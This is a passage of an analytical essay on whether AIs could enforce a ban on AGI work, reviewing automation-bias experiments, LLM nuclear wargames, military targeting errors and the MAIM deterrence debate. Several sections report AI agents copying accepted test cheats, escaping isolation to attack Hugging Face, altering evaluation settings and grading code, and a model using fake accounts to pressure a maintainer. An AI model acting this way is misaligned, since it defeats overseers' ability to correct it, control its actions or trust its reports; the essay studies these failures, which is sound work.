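*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants decided whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from features such as the shape of its wings and tail. After five untimed practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds in which they had ten or seven seconds and could not see the whole aircraft. Once they had answered, a "team member" recommended an answer, which was right or wrong at random, and they could change their own. Some participants were told that this adviser was an AI and others that it was a human analyst, and it was described as either extensively tested or still in testing.

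People changed their answer in 23% of the rounds in which they received advice. Horowitz and Kahn estimated that, after advice from an AI, people with the least background in AI would switch 20% of the time, those in the middle 25%, and those with the most 16%. They compare this pattern to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overrate their understanding of it.

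These numbers are weaker evidence of automation bias than they look, because Horowitz and Kahn counted every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right. The task was also too hard for most participants. They averaged 2.65 correct answers in five practice rounds with two possible answers each, which is barely better than guessing, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice.

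A follow-up comes closer to what a veto requires. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 of the earlier participants, all aged 25 or under with some university education. This time they looked only at the easier rounds, where the picture showed enough for participants to check the advice. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on an AI's advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the comparison group.

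Those percentages appear to be shares of all trials with AI advice, including those where the advice was right. When Kahn and colleagues analysed only the trials with wrong advice, adjusting for factors such as age and practice scores, their estimates were about twice as high, at 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public. By that measure, cadets resisted wrong recommendations about 92% of the time, close to the 90% assumed in the human veto example.

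The 92% figure is not the success rate to expect from a reviewer in a command centre, because each participant committed to an answer before seeing the machine's, whereas a duty officer usually sees the alarm first. The measure also counts only people who switched, so it leaves out those whose first answer was wrong and matched the machine's.

The adviser was also wrong about half the time, and no agency would deploy an enforcement AI that made errors that often. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more automation-bias errors when a machine is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. A person reviewing the decisions of a more reliable enforcement AI might therefore make more of these errors.

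The experiment provides much less evidence about how often a reviewer would veto a true alarm. Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials. Only about half of the trials had correct advice, so that figure would mean participants turned down about nine out of ten correct recommendations. It probably includes many people who already had the right answer and no reason to change it. The experiment could not measure missed detections, because participants never had to notice something that the machine had failed to report.

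Kahn and colleagues think military training and lessons about AI may explain the cadets' better results, but they say they cannot prove it. The cadets were already better at the task, with practice scores of 77% against the public's 52%, although the gap in automation bias remained after adjusting for practice scores. The public also took the test in 2022, three years before the cadets.

The most encouraging result is that the cadets considered how well their adviser had been tested. They switched answers 8.5% of the time when it had been extensively tested and 4.6% when testing was still under way. The young public switched at almost the same rate in both cases (11.7% and 11.4%). If training explains this difference between the groups, it could also teach reviewers where a particular machine tends to fail, which Petrov knew about his own system.

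### A president with fifteen minutes

Identifying an aircraft in ten seconds is stressful mainly because there is so little time. To study a decision with far more at stake, Sharon Weiner of American University and Moritz Kütt of IFSH, a peace research institute in Hamburg, built a virtual-reality simulation called *The Nuclear Biscuit*, after the nickname for the card that carries a president's launch codes. According to Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security, the study ran from September to December 2021. The participants were Princeton students and policy professionals in Washington.

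Julian Borger, a reporter for *The Guardian*, played the president in a simulation and described it in an article reprinted in ISPR's *'15 minutes to save the world'*. A voice announced that sensors had detected 299 missiles launched from Russia, and that there was high confidence they were heading for the American mainland, most likely for the missile silos. The national security adviser was stuck in traffic, and the military aide carrying the launch plans would not offer an opinion. According to IFSH's *15 Minutes to Save the World*, the player has 15 minutes to respond and can choose among strikes that would kill 5 to 45 million people.

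Most participants launched. Kütt told *The Guardian* that most chose an escalatory option and very few decided not to respond, according to VRScout's *VR Game Lets You Launch (Or Not Launch) A Nuclear Strike*. Weiner added that people wished they knew more but felt pressure to decide, and some seemed to pick an option just to get it over with. No paper giving the number of participants or the exact launch rate has turned up. In a seminar summary for Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security, Weiner and Kütt describe one experiment and two controlled observations, and say the results cast doubt on whether any president would decide rationally under an incoming strike. They have since deposited transcripts of the sessions and follow-up interviews in *Nuclear Biscuit* (Weiner and Kütt, 2025), so other researchers can count the launches.

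The list of options may explain some of these launches, because a person given a folder of strikes and a deadline may feel that the task is to pick one. Weiner and Kütt have co-written an unpublished manuscript on how the set of options affects decisions in a nuclear crisis (listed in Slovic 2026, *Charting a Path Beyond Nuclear Weapons*). Slovic, a psychologist who studies risk, and four colleagues worry in *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) that the subtle cues and biases that affect what people buy in a supermarket could also affect leaders in a nuclear crisis. Similarly, the checklist that American officers used in June 1980 gave them no option for distrusting the computer. If a reviewer's screen offered only "approve" and "reject", some people would probably approve strikes that they would have postponed if they could have sent inspectors.

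The simulation is better evidence about how people act under pressure than about how well they judge alarms. Participants heard that the sensors had detected an attack with high confidence, so those who launched may have reasonably believed that the attack was real and wanted to retaliate. The study also cannot show how people would act if the stakes were real. Students in headsets may have found it easier to launch because nobody would die, and some may have wanted to see what happened next. But real terror could make a president more anxious to act before the missiles land. Brezhnev's reported trembling during the 1972 exercise suggests that fear can make a leader hesitate, but it is a single anecdote. Experiments are unlikely to settle whether real stakes would make a launch more or less likely, because nobody can ethically make volunteers believe that they are about to kill millions of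 people.

### The missile crews who supposedly refused

According to a popular story, the US Air Force ran a full launch exercise in the late 1970s without telling the missile crews it was an exercise, and up to a third of them refused to launch. If this had happened, it would be the best measurement anyone has of how many people refuse an order they believe is real.

The story has no traceable source, and no official record of the exercise has turned up. The person who asks about it in the online discussion *ICBM missile crews refusing to launch?* remembers reading it somewhere, and a reply suggests that it may come from *WarGames*, a 1983 film that opens with such a test.

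Nautilus Institute's *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01 Nuclear Weapon System Operational Testing* confirms that the United States regularly tests its launch system, including simulated Minuteman launches twice a year. The performance figures are secret, and the report concludes that the overall probability that a launch order would work is unknown. During the Cold War, crews spent much of each shift preparing for surprise inspections, according to the National Park Service's *Minuteman Missle*. When they received a launch order, both officers had to agree that its codes were authentic and then turn their keys at the same time.

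Even if the military published its scores, they would only measure how quickly and accurately crews follow a procedure they know is a drill. An officer who might refuse a real order has no reason to refuse in a drill. Drills also train people not to hesitate, and someone who has turned the key hundreds of times may find it harder to refuse a real order. An agency that wanted reviewers to use their veto would have to run drills in which refusing was the right answer.

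### Language models in command of nuclear states

An enforcing AI would make such decisions itself, so how AI models behave in a crisis matters at least as much. The first well-known studies are from 2024 and used models that are now several generations old. Rivera and colleagues (2024) ran wargames among invented nations. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that most models in these games escalated, with sudden, unpredictable jumps, and in rare cases used nuclear weapons. Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared models with national-security experts in a US–China crisis game that had no nuclear options. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and their choices shifted when the scenario changed.

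In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) used newer models and longer games, and gave the models a memory of their opponents' past actions. Payne, who studies strategy at King's College London, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two invented nuclear powers. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both sides moved at once, and sometimes a random "accident" replaced a nuclear-level move with a more extreme one.

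At least one model used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases an accident escalated an already extreme move by GPT-5.2 to all-out war. After one side made a nuclear-level move, the other backed down only 25% of the time. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. The mildest move any model made was to return to the starting position, which accounted for 6.9% of choices.

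Payne suggests that training may have made conceding harder for models than escalating, or that the models feared for their reputation. The rules of the game offer a simpler explanation for much of their behavior, because they gave a model trying to win little reason to concede. Whichever side escalated further gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. Nuclear weapons wore down both sides' forces, but civilian deaths did not affect the score. A game ended in mutual destruction only if both sides chose all-out war in the same turn. Payne also told the models that one of the leaders was unpredictable and had a high tolerance for risk, and in some scenarios that the opportunity might not come again.

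Deadlines seemed to make a big difference, particularly to GPT-5.2.

| | Games with no deadline | Games with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2's wins against the other models | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| GPT-5.2's use of tactical nuclear weapons | 17% of games | Every game |
| Claude's wins against the other models | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |

GPT-5.2 usually showed restraint, so its opponents came to expect it and were unprepared when the model escalated near the end. In one deadline game, it wrote that time pressure and the threat to its survival might bias it toward worst-case interpretations. But six turns later it chose a large nuclear campaign, so a model that can describe its own bias does not necessarily correct for it.

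Payne admits that the deadlines were part of the scenarios, so their effect can't be fully separated from the effect of the stories. Some of the deadline scenarios involved a regime's survival or the fear of a first strike, which could encourage escalation even without a deadline. There were also only twelve games with deadlines. The finding still matters for enforcement, because the case for letting an AI act alone is strongest when a project is hours from success, and the AI would then be under this sort of pressure. Testing such a system without deadlines could make it look much safer than it is.

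Jensen and colleagues, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies and Scale AI, found much less nuclear use with a different method. Experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about crises that might escalate. Eight models answered each version of the multiple-choice questions about these scenarios five times, giving about 380,000 answers in total. In the crisis scenarios, every model chose to use nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time. The models chose threats much more often, in 8% to 22% of answers depending on the model.

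GPT-5.2 took part in both studies, so differences between models cannot explain the whole gap. Part of it arises because one study counted games and the other counted single answers. A model that used nuclear weapons in 2% of its turns would use them at least once in about 28% of 16-turn games, and Payne's games averaged roughly 16 turns. But GPT-5.2 used them in 64% of its games. Most of the remaining gap probably comes from the set-up, since the benchmark had no opponent, no score and no earlier defeats to avenge. Neither percentage is a good forecast of what a model would do in an actual crisis, but together they show how much the answer depends on the situation the experimenters build.

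In some prompts, Jensen and colleagues added sentences that described a threat to the state's survival and mentioned a strategic nuclear strike as a possible response. The share of answers that chose a nuclear threat or strike rose by 8.3 percentage points for the Chinese model DeepSeek, and by about four points for GPT-5.2 and GLM, another Chinese model. The other five models showed no significant change. The country that a model was advising had a larger effect. Averaged across the models, the rate was 31% for North Korea and 10% for the United States in otherwise identical scenarios. Jensen and colleagues point out that some of the differences between countries may reflect real doctrine, since many answers for China cited its promise not to use nuclear weapons first. In an enforcing AI, this sensitivity to country would be a serious fault, because a suspicious chip purchase should count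 equally whoever made it. Designers could test for it by swapping the countries' names and checking whether the verdict changed.

The models were also inconsistent. A model's five answers to the same crisis prompt all matched in only 43% of cases, and in 24% they included both a nuclear and a non-nuclear choice. An enforcing AI this unstable might attack a data centre one day and clear it the next on the same evidence. Consistency alone would not make such an AI safe, however, since Gemini was the most consistent model in these scenarios and also chose to use nuclear weapons most often.

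The lack of real stakes affects experiments on models differently from experiments on people. A volunteer in a headset knows that nothing will explode. A model receives text or data in both a simulation and a real crisis, so a convincing simulation may be a fairer test of a model than of a person. But models can also recognise a game, especially one between "State Alpha" and "State Beta". Payne suggests that models may treat nuclear weapons as ordinary tools because they lack the fear that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962. If so, higher stakes would make people more careful but would not change how models behave.

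Neither study set out to test how well a model judges a doubtful warning. Payne's accidents came closest, because a model saw its opponent escalate and could not know whether the opponent had meant to. A much more direct test would give a model the evidence that Petrov had and count how often it calls the alarm false. That experiment would be inexpensive to run and more useful for judging an enforcing AI than another wargame.

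### Agents that copy an accepted cheat

Having several unreliable AI monitors check each other works only if they make different mistakes. Experiments published in November 2026 give a reason to doubt that they would, at least if they can see each other's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments whose designs and predictions were registered before the results came in. They involved 20,111 AI agents, about 80% of them running on one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna.

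Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that every correct solution failed. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy a test and told agents to report any task they could not complete. An agent could honestly submit correct code that failed or report the problem, or it could cheat by writing code that returned the wrong answer the faulty test expected. In some conditions, agents could read a record of what their teammates had submitted and whether the system had accepted it.

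| What the GPT-5.6 Luna agents saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| The problem alone | 7% |
| An empty team record, and a statement that code passing the visible tests is accepted | 33% |
| A record containing only honest work | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat that the system had accepted | 94% |
| A teammate's cheat that an AI reviewer had nearly always rejected | 34% |

Vaid offers two explanations for the copying. The "accepted" label may act as permission, and the record also shows agents a method that works. Both probably contribute. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when Vaid added a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheat, so the label mattered. But most agents still copied the cheat, and many copied even cheats that the reviewer had rejected.

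Cheating also spread through larger groups. In networks of 256 agents, each could see the work of six neighbours, and Vaid planted one agent that always cheated. On the first problem, the share of cheaters rose from 11% in the first round to 30% three rounds later. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. But when the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

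The models differed a great deal. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases and never copied the accepted cheat. That is reassuring, but only about one model on one kind of task. Vaid mentions another 2026 study in which an earlier Claude model copied its teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did. An agency could not assume that a developer's next model would behave like the last one.

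Vaid's agents were doing the work rather than monitoring it, so the results apply to monitors only by analogy. In the one experiment with an AI reviewer, the reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats. But it had the code in front of it and a clear rule to apply. It also judged each submission without knowing what any other reviewer had decided, so it couldn't copy another reviewer's mistake.

If monitors behaved like the agents in these experiments, letting them see each other's verdicts would remove most of the benefit of having several. GPT-4.1, for example, cheated 9% of the time when its record contained no accepted cheat and 86% of the time when it contained one. If two such agents worked separately and their errors were unrelated, both would cheat about 0.8% of the time. If the second could see the first's accepted cheat, both would cheat about 7.7% of the time, nearly ten times as often.

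The same thing could happen with accusations. Three monitors might agree that a data centre was breaking the rules because the second and third had read the first one's finding. Their agreement would look like strong confirmation to an official, much as the rising count of missiles did on Petrov's screen.

Vaid's results on warnings suggest a partial remedy. When an honest agent warned its teammates about the faulty test, 20% of them cheated if the record did not label the cheat as accepted, and 82% cheated after the system had accepted it. A dissenting monitor would therefore have the most influence before the first verdict circulated. The simplest rule would be for every monitor to record its judgment and reasons before seeing the others'.

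Keeping monitors apart would stop them from copying each other, but they could still share errors that come from similar training. In Jensen and colleagues' benchmark, how much the models agreed depended on the question. Of the 28 possible pairs of models, 27 differed significantly on how far to escalate a crisis, but none did on whether a state should pursue nuclear weapons. Every model advised against pursuing them at least 99% of the time, whether its developer was American or Chinese. Using models from different companies would therefore help with the first kind of question but hardly at all with the second. Running one model several times and taking a majority vote would reduce its random variation but not any bias it had.

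Nobody has measured whether different AI models would tend to make the same mistakes when detecting forbidden AGI work. Researchers could test this before anyone arms a system by giving several models the same innocent but suspicious-looking cases and counting how often they are wrong about the same ones.

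## Field evidence: automated weapons and AI agents in use

Armed forces already use machines that pick out targets, and official inquiries have examined some of the mistakes. In some cases the machine had false information, and in others a person approved an action without checking it. In July 2026, AI agents attacked computers that nobody had told them to attack, pursuing goals that their operators had not set.

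Nuclear warning systems have often received wrong inputs, as in 1983, when sunlight caused a false alarm from a Soviet satellite. People have also approved actions without checking the warning. In June 1980, SAC's duty officer alerted the bombers without first comparing the display with the sensors. Warning computers have no goals of their own, so the nuclear record includes no case of a machine pursuing them.

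### A Patriot crew with one minute to decide

Patriot is an American system that shoots down missiles and aircraft. Its computer classifies each object on the radar, and depending on the mode, either the crew or the computer fires. Early on 23 March 2003, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet returning from a mission over Iraq, killing both people on board.

The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) reports that the battery's display showed an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, coming straight at the crew. The crew sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, a coded signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired, as their rules of engagement allowed.

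Several faults had coincided. The computer's criteria for anti-radiation missiles covered models from around the world, so they were broad enough to fit a jet beginning its descent. The Tornado's IFF had probably lost power without any warning in the cockpit. Coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted code, but the battery had not loaded it. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had a poor picture of the surrounding airspace. The RAF's board of inquiry thought the missing equipment might also help explain why the codes were missing. If so, this was a common-cause failure, in which one late shipment weakened two safeguards.

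The crew could have held fire, and the board found that if they had, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained them to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, and their training had concentrated on recognising threats rather than false alarms. They also believed the Tornado was a missile aimed at them, so they had reason to think waiting would kill them.

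On 2 April another Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, after classifying the aircraft as a ballistic missile. Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger, recounts in his 2018 book *Army of None* that an officer ordered the launchers made ready as a precaution. The officer meant only to prepare for a launch, much as Soviet leaders could have done by sending the preliminary command, but the Patriot was in automatic mode and fired once the launchers were ready, with no further step required.

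The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, nevertheless judged Patriot's missile defence in the war a substantial success. Patriot engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it defended. Other sensors confirmed eight of the interceptions, and the ninth probably succeeded too. Counting the two friendly aircraft, Patriot made 11 engagements, so 18% were friendly fire, a rate the U.S. Army Research Laboratory called unacceptable.

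The base rate explains much of this. Engineers had designed the largely automatic procedure for heavy missile attacks, when many of the objects on the radar would be hostile. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the 30 days of the war, more than 4,000 for each enemy missile. The board estimated that the 60 or so Patriot units had millions of chances to observe a friendly aircraft. If there were two million, the two shootdowns are an error rate of one in a million, the same as that of the illustrative AGI monitor whose alarms were mostly false. Patriot's alarms were more reliable than the monitor's only because it had nine real missiles to detect in a month.

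The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more oversight and control. It was also puzzled that nobody had fixed the encrypted identification friend or foe (IFF) system, which had performed badly in many training exercises before the war.

### The *Vincennes* and a correct display

On 3 July 1988, fifteen years before the Patriot crew's error, the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people aboard. Its crew had misread a correct display, whereas the Patriot crew believed a wrong one. The ship's Aegis system tracked aircraft and displayed their height, speed and IFF codes. The crew had to identify each aircraft, and the captain decided whether to fire.

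The *Vincennes* was exchanging fire with Iranian gunboats at the time. The airliner had just taken off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that the Iranian military also used. The ship's crew mistook it for an F-14 fighter and reported that it was descending towards them. The ship's recordings later showed that it had been climbing steadily along a commercial route and sending a civilian code.

Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who investigated for the Navy, concluded that stress and unconscious distortion of the data might have played a major part. Captain Will Rogers decided to fire less than four minutes after first hearing that the aircraft might be a threat. Later investigations also blamed errors by overwhelmed personnel, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). Anyone who had compared two altitude readings could have corrected the mistake, and one officer suggested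 that the aircraft might be an airliner. The captain of a nearby frigate, the USS *Sides*, had judged the same aircraft to be no threat.

This is the best field case for taking people out of the decision. A machine applying a fixed rule to the recorded flight path would probably have held its fire, because the aircraft was climbing and sending a civilian code, whereas the Tornado was descending and sent no code. But Aegis also gave the crew imperfect information. They believed the aircraft had sent a military code, probably because an operator's equipment had picked up a reply from another aircraft back at Bandar Abbas. An automatic system that attributed that reply to the airliner might have fired too. The displays also showed altitude as a number without indicating whether it was rising or falling, so a busy crew had to work that out.

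### The school in Minab

Both of those crews thought something was about to attack them. In Minab, a city in southern Iran, the target was a building that posed no threat and could not move.

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026 and struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. They had help from the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines intelligence from many sources. American officials used it to identify priority targets and help choose weapons, according to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026). On the first morning, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school. Airwars (2026), a group that tracks civilian deaths in war, counts at least 157 people killed, the vast majority of them children.

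Investigators sent their findings to US Central Command in April, an official told CNN in a story carried by KEYT. The Pentagon had not published them by 26 November, so most of what outsiders know comes from anonymous officials. Bloomberg's reporting is the most detailed, and *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises it in a partisan newsletter. CNN's sources added that intelligence warnings were ignored, according to *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (The New Arab, 2026).

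| When | What reportedly happened |
|---|---|
| By 2017 | Walls and separate entrances cut the school off from the military compound around it |
| 2018 | A satellite image showed painted walls, a soccer pitch and playground markings |
| 2019 | An analyst noticed the changes but logged them in a system with no connection to the main intelligence database |
| Before the war | The Pentagon cut its civilian-protection staff by about 90%, and Central Command's team from ten people to one |
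| Before the strike | Officials ignored repeated warnings, some of them built into the targeting software, to check old intelligence again |
| 28 February 2026 | Two Tomahawk missiles hit the school and its grounds |

Erfan's headline overstates the role of AI. In the text, investigators list overreliance on AI as one cause, along with outdated intelligence, old satellite images and staff cuts. Maven let staff vet targets in minutes instead of hours. Some reportedly expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, but in this case it did not. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike, the company enabled Maven to look for inconsistencies that human reviewers had missed.

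Bloomberg's sources and CNN's seem to disagree about whether the software raised a warning. Both could be right if the alerts were general reminders that a file was old, or if they came from a program other than Maven. Whether the software warned staff about this site affects who was at fault. If it did and they went ahead to save time, a human check failed. If it did not, staff were relying on Maven for a check it did not perform.

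It is also unclear how much AI contributed to choosing the school. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Claude, Anthropic's language model, was part of Maven and suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude helped identify points of interest but did not create targets directly. Bloomberg reported that Maven recommended the site, while David Petraeus, a retired general, believes that a human made the final decision, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Petraeus is probably right, but a final human decision is a weak safeguard when officers approve a thousand targets in a day.

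In the latest official findings, a United Nations fact-finding mission reported in September that there were reasonable grounds to believe the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. According to Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, the mission rejected the idea that missiles aimed at the neighbouring military site had hit the school by accident. This is compatible with the leaks, because officers can deliberately aim at a building that they wrongly believe is part of a naval base. The 2018 image suggests that they should have known better. In a legal analysis, *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, Rona (2026) argues that the mission could have said more to make its case convincing.

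The analyst's correction would have prevented the strike if it had reached the database. So would a review by a civilian-protection official, which never took place, or a fresh look at satellite images. The school would still have been there a week later, so the hurry came from the pace of the campaign. A suspected data centre would also stay in place, but officials could put themselves under the same needless pressure by ordering an AI to clear a long list of sites at once.

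### A false report about a Chinese ship

That spring, another AI-assisted mistake much more closely resembled the work of an AI enforcing a ban. An AI model wrongly told an analyst at a special operations command that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for nuclear weapons, and an intelligence report with that claim circulated in the US military, according to Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. American forces prepared to board the ship and sent up aircraft before anyone established that the report was false. One source said the episode "almost started a war" (Walker, 2026, *AI-Generated “Intel” Nearly Sparked US War With China*).

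The story relies on four anonymous sources, so its details may change. If it is right, the analyst's involvement may have made the error harder to catch, because commanders received a human analyst's report, which would look more trustworthy than a chatbot's answer. An agency that wanted people to check an AI's accusations would need to label which claims came from the AI and which a person had confirmed independently.

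### Agents that went beyond their task

The machines in the military cases did roughly what people had built them to do, but in July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, an August 2026 report by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had supposedly isolated from each other had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them had joined the attack. Their main motive seems to have been to learn how the evaluation was scored, rather than to steal the answers.

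OpenAI had given the agents a test, and no operator had chosen the scoring system as a target. Isolation was supposed to contain the agents, so once it failed, stopping them depended on staff noticing what they were doing. According to an OpenAI account quoted that November in *AI #195*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, five agents also used other agents' work to run commands on OpenAI's own research computers on 19 July. They changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code. This behavior would be especially dangerous in an enforcing AI, because an agent that can alter its supervisors' tests can hide the evidence that something is wrong with it.

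In the same month, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and made fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. This happened during a cybersecurity test run by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. The model had internet access, and its cyber safeguards were off. The institute says no harm resulted. Anthropic later called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". This case is less clear than the Hugging Face one because the model may still have been trying to complete its assigned task, but it used deception against someone outside the test.

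In October 2026, the institute reported the results of a replay in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident*. Telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often. Yet when researchers asked it separately, the model often said such an attack would be harmful. Interviewing an enforcing AI about its values would therefore be a poor way to predict its behavior. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so it is unclear how much of the improvement would carry over to real use.

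The fake accounts are the detail most relevant to a human veto, because the model was trying to influence a software maintainer, who decides whether to accept other people's code. The Patriot's computer gave its crew a wrong classification, but it had no goal that the crew could have blocked by refusing to fire. An enforcing AI with the goal of getting its strike approved could choose which evidence to show the reviewer, or make some up. The reviewer's separate evidence would therefore have to come from a source the AI could not tamper with.

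Both incidents happened in tests of hacking ability, so they are a poor guide to how often an AI built for monitoring would behave this way. But they show that isolation and instructions can fail with current models. An enforcing AI authorised to carry out cyber sabotage would have the same dangerous skills as the agents in these tests.

### The decisions that nobody investigates

A handful of cases can prove that a type of failure happens, but not how often. Disasters lead to inquiries, but people seldom write reports about correct automated decisions. The 2003 Patriot review is unusual because it counted successes as well as failures.

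Even successful interceptions can be hard to count. After the 1991 Gulf War, later analysis lowered the Patriot's reported kill rate against Iraqi Scud missiles from 40–50% to 5–10%, according to The Register (2004). In the same war, a software fault caused a Patriot battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, to fail to track a Scud that then hit an Army barracks and killed 28 Americans. A comparison of automated and human defences based only on friendly-fire cases would leave out both these deaths and the lives saved by successful interceptions.

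The Iran campaign had hit about 13,000 targets by the end of its first month. Nobody has published a count of the mistaken strikes, so the error rate is unknown. It would be very low if the strike on the school were the only mistake, but a mistaken strike on an empty warehouse would attract far less attention. The deaths on flight 655 also show that crews without AI can make errors just as terrible, so the Minab strike alone is not enough evidence to tell whether Maven made mistakes more or less likely.

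AI incidents are also hard to count. The 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face could see each other's messages, so they are closer to one observation than to 700, and developers have little reason to publicly report every test in which their agents followed the rules.

Larry Lewis, who briefed the Defense Science Board on Patriot in 2003 and later advised the government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk was "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards", rather than whether a human or a machine decided. For an enforcing AI, inspectors would need to check a random sample of the sites it had acted against and the sites it had cleared, including those nobody complained about. They could do this easily for suspended accounts, but after covert sabotage they would have to do it without the owner's help.

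## Argument by analogy: where the nuclear comparison holds and where it fails

Most of the evidence about letting machines decide to use force comes from nuclear weapons. It helps with policing AGI only as far as the two problems are alike, and analysts have argued about how alike they are since March 2025, when *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, described how AI powers might restrain each other by threatening sabotage. The paper named this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) after mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War situation in which neither superpower could attack the other without being destroyed in return.

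### Who draws the comparison, and what they infer

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang infer from MAD that a frightening threat can keep the peace. If every state knows its rivals can wreck a project aimed at ASI, none gains much by starting one. They contrast this with Yudkowsky's "pivotal act" because states already have the cyberweapons and motives to make such threats.

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, listed seven features that made MAD work and looked for each in AI. They thought four were missing: a clear red line, attacks that everyone can see coming, certainty about who attacked, and a shared understanding of the situation. They doubted the other three: that the means of retaliation would survive a first strike, that retaliation would succeed, and that nobody would lose control of the weapons. Mazarr's RAND essay, *Promoting Stability on the Path to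 Superintelligence*, makes a more basic objection. Cold War peace depended on each side's ability to strike second, which left neither with a good reason to strike first, but MAIM relies on striking first.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, replied that the parallel was a teaching device. They wrote that MAD works by retaliation and MAIM by pre-emption, like American action against Iran's nuclear programme, so MAIM needs neither a surviving arsenal nor certainty about who did the damage. That answers several of the seven points, but if the two regimes work differently, the decades of peace under MAD are not evidence that MAIM would keep the peace.

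In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, a later review of the exchange, Delaney estimates a roughly 25% chance that sabotage or the threat of it delays American AI by at least six months. Delaney gets this figure by multiplying three guesses: a 70% chance that China expects an American ASI to leave it nearly powerless, a 60% chance that China then resorts to sabotage, and a 60% chance that the United States backs down. Delaney treats the guesses as largely independent, but notes that China would be less likely to attack if it expected Washington to escalate.

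Frelinger and Mueller (2026) draw a different lesson from the same history in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. They think the United States should copy what stabilized the nuclear rivalry by making its AI industry resilient and preparing to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons. Mazarr proposes a similar alternative to MAIM.

None of these people proposes giving the decision to a machine. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), a critique of MAIM, mentions only in passing that a state's sabotage plans might already be automatic. But using an AI as the enforcer would be an obvious way to carry out a MAIM-style threat, and taking humans out of the decision makes each difference from the nuclear case matter more.

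### Retaliation and prevention

Nuclear retaliation comes after the harm, when a launch saves few people at home because most of its value lay in deterring the attack. If a Soviet officer in Perimeter's bunker had wrongly refused to launch, his refusal would have done his own country little further harm and spared millions of Americans. Wrongly refusing to stop an AGI project, however, lets the harm happen. The rule people draw from Petrov, to hold back when in doubt, is therefore much more dangerous in AGI enforcement, and this is the best argument that the nuclear comparison is unfair to an enforcing AI.

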